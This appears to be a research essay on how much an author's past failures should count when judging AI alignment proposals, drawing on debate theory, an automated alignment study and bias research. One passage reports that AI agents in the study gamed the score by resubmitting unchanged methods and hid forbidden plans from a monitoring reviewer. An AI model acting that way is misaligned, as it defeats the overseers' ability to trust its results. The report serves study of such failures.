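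Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore earns very little, and Bob beats her obfuscated argument without having to find the flaw.

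The theorem shows that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from doing well on average, and it needs computing power comparable to hers. If she is honest, she can do well against any Bob, but only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion.

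Many good arguments are not stable, because a series of small understatements can make a sound argument look weak. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, and Bob gives each step 95% when he should give it 100%, the probability that the whole chain holds falls to about 60%. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence is less affected by such errors. Without stability, the protocol may fail to establish some true answers, but it still doesn't reward dishonest ones. The safety guarantee becomes weaker if the debaters create stability by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence, because the pieces then have to be independent and the protocol doesn't check that they are.

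Barnes said she was really impressed by the technical work, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had already said in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving added in the comments that the debaters, Alice and Bob, must be similar, since Alice could hide things from Bob if she were much stronger, and that a systematic bias in the human judge could break the method.

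The main theorem in the first version of the paper also contained an error, which nobody pointed out in the discussion under the announcement. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is from July 2026. So a reader who accepted the 2025 theorem because it was mathematics, without checking the proof, was still trusting the authors. Being able to check a proof without trusting its authors helps such a reader only if someone competent has actually checked it.

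### From the theorem to real models

Even a correct proof leaves much about a safety proposal unproven. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good strategy for Bob exists by describing an algorithm that would construct it. Nobody can run this algorithm, because each step uses the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would teach a real model the strategy.

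Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages of text, with stronger AI models standing in for the human judge. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that revealed nothing. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can learn, and say that the small size of their models doesn't fully explain the failure.

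Guan and Hou may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. Both debaters started as copies of a model with only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to make accurate estimates rather than to win points from the prover, so it wasn't quite playing the game in the theorem. A success would have been more informative than this failure, because it would have shown that training can work even under poor conditions.

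### Scoring methods by their results

An experiment that measures an author's method directly can make her record nearly irrelevant. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study that collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, came close to doing this. It mainly tested whether AI systems could invent training methods that correct known faults in other models.

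The researchers, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, chose ten faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closed on three to five tests. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any test showed no improvement.

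Several precautions reduced the need for trust. The agents had to write down each method before seeing its result, so they couldn't make up a rationale afterwards. They never saw the test questions, and for each fault the researchers kept back another test that the agents didn't know about. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original ones.

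The 28 people averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its other abilities.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison wasn't equal. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. A best score is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods got scores that differed only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

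Those 150 methods amount to an unimpressive track record, since most did worse than the winner and some damaged the model's other abilities. But readers don't need to judge the winning method by those failures, because the hidden test measured it directly. The failures matter only because the number of attempts helps a reader judge how much of the best score was luck.

The researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that it hardly matters who first thought of a method once someone can easily test and revise it.

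The study's code and tests are public, so another laboratory could repeat the main experiments. Outsiders can't repeat one other result, because it used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving that version and brought its score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this same audit, whereas in the main experiments the audit was a separate test.

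The monitoring system caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from a detected cheating attempt. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

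### Claims about systems nobody has built

The study covers only faults that existing tests can measure, and it didn't examine whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. People also worry most about systems more powerful than a model a few times the size of a small one. If Soares is right that an AI might behave differently once it had a real opportunity to seize power, no test on today's models can settle whether a method would still work then.

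*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, describes what could go wrong if AI systems did most of the alignment research. They and their human colleagues might fail to find a way to align the next model, but they would at least know it. It would be worse if they produced convincing research with a serious error that nobody noticed, because they would then be confident in a model that wasn't aligned. The paper argues that this is a real risk because many important alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise.

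Whether debate would work in practice depends partly on how often the questions people care about have stable arguments. Barnes thinks questions without them are easy to find, though they may be fairly rare. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, said that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect them to apply what they learn on checkable problems to problems that are harder to check. He saw the practical question as how much it would cost to make this more reliable by training with debate.

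The reasons for such opinions fall well short of a proof, and they rest partly on unwritten experience, where even Yudkowsky gave authority some weight. The relevant record is how the researcher's similar judgements turned out. If she predicted that each of her five methods would carry over to larger models, and none did, that counts directly against her when she predicts it of a new one.

Other experts can judge the method too, but they have their own biases. Irving worried about people using scalable oversight to judge AI-generated safety research because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". An author can also make part of her judgement checkable by predicting how her method will do on the next larger model before anyone tries it. A few correct predictions would be some reason to trust her about the next model up, but less reason to trust her about a system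 far beyond that one.

### How much of the record survives a review

Checks on a proposal range from a quick reading to a verified proof. In the hard field from the previous section, a new idea had a 12.5% chance of working if its author had no record and a 9.5% chance if she had failed five times. Suppose an ordinary review passes 90% of proposals that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, passing the review multiplies the odds that a proposal would work by 9. Passing a much stricter review, which passes 99% of proposals that would work and 0.1% of those that wouldn't, multiplies the odds by 990.

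| What the reader knows | Author with no record | Author with five failures |
|---|---|---|
| No review yet | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Passed the ordinary review | 56% | 48% |
| Passed the strict review | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The ordinary review makes both proposals much more credible but widens the gap between them from three percentage points to eight. Only the strict review makes the author's record nearly irrelevant. Even then, the remaining chance of failure is 1.0% for the author with five failures and 0.7% for the other, a difference that could matter if a failure would be catastrophic.

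These figures assume that a review catches both authors' mistakes equally often, which may be wrong. Suppose the researcher's five methods failed because of errors that reviewers found persuasive, and 30% of her unsound proposals pass the ordinary review. Passing it then multiplies the odds that her proposal is sound by only 3, which raises the probability from 9.5% to 24%. That is 32 points below the newcomer's 56%. About 8 of those points are due to her lower starting probability, and about 24 to the review being less good at catching her errors.

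An author's past failures can therefore make passing review weaker evidence that the work is sound, because reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. A reviewer who reliably spots arithmetic mistakes may do badly with an author who gets the arithmetic right but consistently makes slightly too generous assumptions.

To find out whether this applies, the reader has to look at how the earlier methods failed. If reviewers rejected all five, that result is about 3.5 times as likely with a 10% pass rate for unsound work as with a 30% rate, so the reader has no special reason to distrust the new review. If all five passed and failed only later, that result is 243 times as likely with the 30% rate. Even two passes out of five favour the 30% rate by about four to one. The reader also needs to include proposals that the author never published, because if authors publish only what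 has passed review, all their known failures will be ones that reviewers missed.

Some checks, such as hidden tests and proof checkers, don't depend on how persuasive the author is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, with revealing gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions of their proof. A person still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions fit the real world.

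When only people can do the checking, a second reviewer helps. If two independent reviewers each pass 30% of the researcher's unsound proposals and 90% of her sound ones, a proposal that passes both reviews has a 48% chance of working. A proposal from an author with five failures whose mistakes are easier to spot has the same chance after one ordinary review. But the second review adds little if the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first.

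## Whether readers can weigh a record without overusing it

The calculations so far assume that readers give an author's record exactly the weight it deserves, but real readers may give it much more. In the hard field, five failures should lower the sixth idea's chance of working from 12.5% to about 9.5%. A reader who has just heard about all five may feel the chance is closer to 1%, or not open the proposal at all.

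Even a correct discount for an author's past failures can stop someone from reading her proposal. Suppose a funder reads only proposals that seem to have at least a 10% chance of working. A newcomer's proposal meets that threshold, but one from an author with past failures is rated three percentage points lower and just misses it, so the funder never reads hers. Among 1,000 authors in her position, about 95 have an idea that would work, and the funder misses them all. The funder won't learn of the mistake unless somebody else tries those ideas.

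Refusing to engage is sometimes reasonable. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander refuses to be moved by clever theories of ancient history, and he can rely on what mainstream historians think instead. A funder of alignment research usually has no settled consensus to rely on, and part of her job is to find methods that others have missed. If she overreacts to failures, she also gives authors a reason to hide them.

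### Experiments on personal attacks

Psychologists have tested how people respond to ad hominem arguments, mostly by comparing their answers with Bayes' rule. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, studied the "ad Hitlerum", which rejects an idea because Hitler favoured it. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this argument depends on how much more often Hitler favoured bad ideas than good ones. In two experiments, the researchers asked participants for the relevant probabilities and calculated from their answers how convincing the argument should be. In a third, they supplied the frequencies. Participants' ratings matched the calculations well, without any adjustment to the model.

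So people seem fairly good at drawing the conclusions their beliefs imply, though the beliefs may be wrong. Someone who thinks that almost nobody succeeds after five failures is being consistent when they treat a bad record as devastating. The third experiment is more encouraging, because it suggests that readers could use real success rates sensibly if anyone collected them.

In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, Oaksford and Hahn (2013) gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues. In one, a speaker has listened to a man argue that Ford cars drive better and now strongly believes it. A second speaker replies that the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". The students rated, from 0 to 100, how convinced the first speaker should be after the reply. Later they rated how strongly the first speaker had believed the opening statement.

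Across the dialogues, the attacks lowered belief in the claim from 50 to 37 on average. They had a larger effect when the speaker had strongly believed the claim (71 to 52) than when the speaker had strongly doubted it (29 to 25), which left less belief to lose. Oaksford and Hahn reproduced 96% of the variation in the average ratings with a model like the formula for source reliability, in which the listener is 99% sure of the source at first and 50% sure after the attack.

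That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the 50% figure and adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to match eight averages. The experiment suggests people respond to attacks in a sensible pattern, but it can't show that they respond by the right amount.

The students also reacted about as strongly to textbook fallacies as to a relevant record. Three kinds of dialogue contained an attack on someone's knowledge, family connections or consistency. The fourth, a control, concerned a scientist who claimed her research was honest although she had twice been caught tampering with results. The researchers found no significant overall difference between the control and the other three. If readers do treat a record of fraud and a father-in-law's business interests as equally damaging, they can't be relied on to weigh records carefully. But the study had only one topic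 for each kind of attack and 32 students, so it could easily have missed a difference.

A larger study, *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024), raises a similar doubt. Its 232 participants received either strong or weak versions of six arguments, including an ad hominem and an ad Hitlerum. The strong versions of those two were not significantly more convincing than the weak ones, though the researchers thought the versions might not have differed enough. Participants gave nearly the same ratings for their own conviction as for someone else's (averages of 46 and 47 out of 100), which makes it less worrying that Oaksford and Hahn asked only about a character in a dialogue.

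Most of this work comes from an overlapping group of researchers who favour the Bayesian account. Independent replications would be useful, especially if they used authors who have failed at something instead of strangers described unflatteringly.

### Setting aside what you already know

Telling readers to ignore the record until they have judged the proposal may not work. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, measured how far ad hominem arguments changed people's beliefs and found people extremely sensitive to whether a fact about the speaker was relevant evidence. They thought it highly unlikely that jurors could suppress this sensitivity when a judge directs them to disregard a witness's past bad character. However, that conclusion extrapolates from everyday arguments to the courtroom.

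Many professional judges say they can set a record aside. In *Giving Reasons Pro Et Contra as a Debiasing Technique*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2016) presented a short case to judges in Swedish municipal courts and to lay judges. In the case, a man on trial for assault claimed self-defence, and one witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. They asked whether this conviction affected the witness's credibility. Of the 239 professional judges who replied, 77% said it made no difference, compared with 62% of the 372 lay judges.

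Zenker and colleagues had asked some of the professional and lay judges to write down reasons for and against the conviction's relevance before answering. This made little difference. Among professional judges, 79% of those who wrote reasons called the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who didn't. Among lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%. The researchers estimated the probability that the exercise reduced the conviction's weight at 87% for professional judges and 38% for lay judges, and called the evidence for an effect weak.

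These answers show what judges say about their reasoning, and a conviction could influence someone who sincerely reports that it doesn't. The researchers also had no agreed correct answer to compare with. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that a funder who already knows about five failures can counter their influence by listing pros and cons. It would be safer for her not to know about them yet.

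### Discounting a surprising proposal twice

Readers also judge authors by what they propose. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 131 people rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after seeing the source make a claim. Ratings rose by about 0.45 points after an expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids helps a severe cough, and fell by about 1.12 after an unexpected one, such as that valium helps.

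In a companion experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was, first without a source and then after learning who had made it. A reliable source, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised the rating by about 1.84 points, while an unreliable source, such as a drug addict, lowered it by about 0.72. Lowering the rating would be right only if the source were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. Some participants may have been rating the speaker as well as the claim, but they seem to have overused the source's bad reputation.

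Lowering your opinion of someone who says something improbable isn't a mistake in itself. The danger is that a reader then uses this lower opinion to mark down the same claim again. In an earlier example, an endorsement from an author who was 60% likely to be reliable raised a method's chance of working from 10% to 31%. That endorsement should also make the reader less sure that the author is reliable, because a reliable author endorses only the 10% of methods that work, while an unreliable one endorses half of all methods:

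(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

Both changes are correct, and the reader should stop there. If she recalculates the method's chance using 23% instead of 60%, she gets 15%, which is too low because it counts the method's improbability twice, first as a low starting probability and then as a reason to distrust the person endorsing it. She should use the 23% for the author's next claim, at least until someone finds out whether this one was true.

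Authors with original ideas suffer most when readers mistake reputation for a track record. If a researcher makes five unorthodox proposals that nobody tests, readers may come to think of her as unreliable, and then treat that reputation as a record of failure when she makes a sixth, even though none of the five has failed. Her record should contain only what happened when people tried her methods or found errors in them.

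Distrust can also build up between groups. Collins and colleagues describe computer simulations in which agents that can treat one another as anti-reliable typically split into opposing camps. Two schools of alignment research could do the same if each took the other's support for a method as evidence against it.

### Names in peer review

Scientists have studied the effect of authors' names most directly in peer review, where researchers assess each other's papers before publication. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference that received 500 papers. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names.

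Reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, even after the researchers accounted for the scores from reviewers who didn't see the names. The odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for a famous author, 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for a top company. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation, a famous author's name would raise it to about 35%, and a top company's to about 41%. Reviewers who could see names also asked for 22% fewer papers to review, and their requests leaned towards papers from top universities and companies.

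In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, which a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate had written together. Reviewers saw the laureate's name, the associate's name or no name. They recommended rejection 65% of the time under the associate's name, 48% with no name and 23% under the laureate's. More than 20% recommended acceptance when they saw the laureate's name, compared with fewer than 2% when they saw the associate's.

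Everyone read the same paper, so the names must have caused the difference in rejection rates. Some difference may be justified, because reviewers can't check everything in a paper, and a laureate's unchecked work may be sounder on average. The 48% rejection rate among reviewers who saw no name isn't necessarily the correct one either, since they may have lacked useful evidence.

The size of the effect is still hard to defend. The odds that a reviewer would *not* recommend rejection were about six times as high under the laureate's name as under the associate's. That would be right only if the odds of deserving to go forward were about six times as high for a laureate's papers as for novices' papers that look equally good on reading. Neither experiment measured how large the effect should be. That would require collecting papers that reviewers had rated equally without names, waiting to see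 which results held up, and comparing the authors.

The six-fold difference is also far larger than five failures would justify in the hard field, where the newcomer's odds of success are only about 1.4 times the failed author's. The comparison is loose because the peer-review experiments concern fame, nobody in them had a record of failed methods, and both names on the finance paper belonged to its real authors. But if readers of safety proposals react to reputations nearly as strongly as those reviewers did, they are more likely to overuse a record than to neglect it.

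### What the NIH changed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has tried to limit the effect of reputation without hiding applicants' names. Reviewers used to score most research grant applications from 1 to 9 on each of five criteria, including the investigators and their institution. For applications due from 25 January 2025, they score only the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility. They also say whether the applicants' expertise and resources are sufficient for the proposed project, and explain any shortcoming.

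The NIH gave two main reasons. It wanted reviewers to focus on whether the research should be done and whether the applicants could do it, and it wanted to reduce bias from the reputation of researchers and institutions. Expertise still counts towards the overall score, so a reviewer can favour a famous applicant, but she has to consider whether that person can do this particular project.

The new rule would greatly help the researcher with five failed methods. She evidently knows how to train and test a model, so her expertise would probably be sufficient. Her failures would matter if they came from badly run experiments, but much less if the experiments were sound and the ideas didn't work. But a reviewer would lose an obvious place to say that her ideas seldom succeed, even if a long record supports it.

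People deciding whom to fund or trust have good reason to consider past records. Unlike a paper, which reports finished work, a grant pays for work that nobody can inspect yet. The funder needs to know whether the applicant will notice that a method is failing, change course and report what happened. In the small set of Long-Term Future Fund grants, people who had already done similar work seemed to do better.

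The case against hiding names is even stronger when a proposal is mostly a promise, because hiding them would remove the most important evidence. In the earlier example, the two developers with identical policies would stop 81% and 27% of dangerous models. A reader who didn't know which developer wrote the policy could do no better than guess the average, 54%, which would be badly wrong for both.

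### Judging first and looking second

A funder can get most of the benefit of both approaches by reading in two stages. In the first stage, someone else removes the names, institutions and obvious self-references from the proposal. The funder reads it and writes down the probability that the method works, her main reasons, and anything she had to take on trust, such as unpublished test results. She gives this to a colleague so that she can't quietly revise it later.

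The funder looks at the record only after writing down her first probability. The record should list successes as well as failures, the total number of attempts, and the cause of each failure where known. Ideally, the person who compiles it hasn't read the new proposal, and so can't be influenced by how strange it sounds. The funder then writes down a second probability and states which fact changed her mind and why.

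Suppose she first writes 40% and then lowers it to 10% after learning of the five failures, which divides the odds by six. In the hard field, five unexplained failures would justify lowering 40% only to about 33%. To defend 10%, she would need a more specific reason. For example, she might have relied on the author's report of an experiment and then learned that the author had misreported two earlier ones. If her only reason is that the record looks bad, she should move back towards 33%.

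Readers who believe that only the argument should count can use the first figure, and those who think records are evidence can use the second. The funder can later check which was more accurate. If the second figures are closer to the outcomes over many proposals, looking at records helped. If they are consistently too low for authors with past failures, she has been overusing their records and can estimate by how much.

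Nobody seems to have tested this exact procedure on safety proposals. The Swedish study suggests caution because writing down reasons did little there, although those judges already knew about the conviction when they wrote. Hiding names won't remove other biases. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people rated arguments on eight political topics. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as quality did. A funder who thinks interpretability is a dead end may mark down even an anonymous interpretability proposal, so a second reader with different views would help.

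### Authors who are easy to recognise

The first stage works badly when readers can guess the author. Alignment is a small field, and many researchers post their ideas publicly before they apply for funding. A regular reader would probably recognise a new version of debate or a proposal built on MIRI's agent foundations. If an experiment uses a model that only Anthropic has, removing the company's name hides very little. Removing enough detail to disguise the author might also remove what a reader needs to judge the method.

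The funder can send such proposals to competent people outside the field, who can check a theorem about debate without knowing its authors' reputations. These reviewers are less useful for judging whether the theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems.

There is often no point in hiding a company's name from someone assessing its policy. A reader can still assess the tests, thresholds and deadlines first, and write down what the policy would achieve if the company followed it. The company's past conduct belongs in a second judgement, about how likely it is to follow the policy.

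For everything else, readers should write down who they think the author is, and how sure they are, before they give their first probability. The funder can then compare the first probabilities given to recognised and unrecognised authors with similar records. If recognised authors with past failures get much lower probabilities for work of similar quality, their records are already affecting the stage that was supposed to exclude that information.
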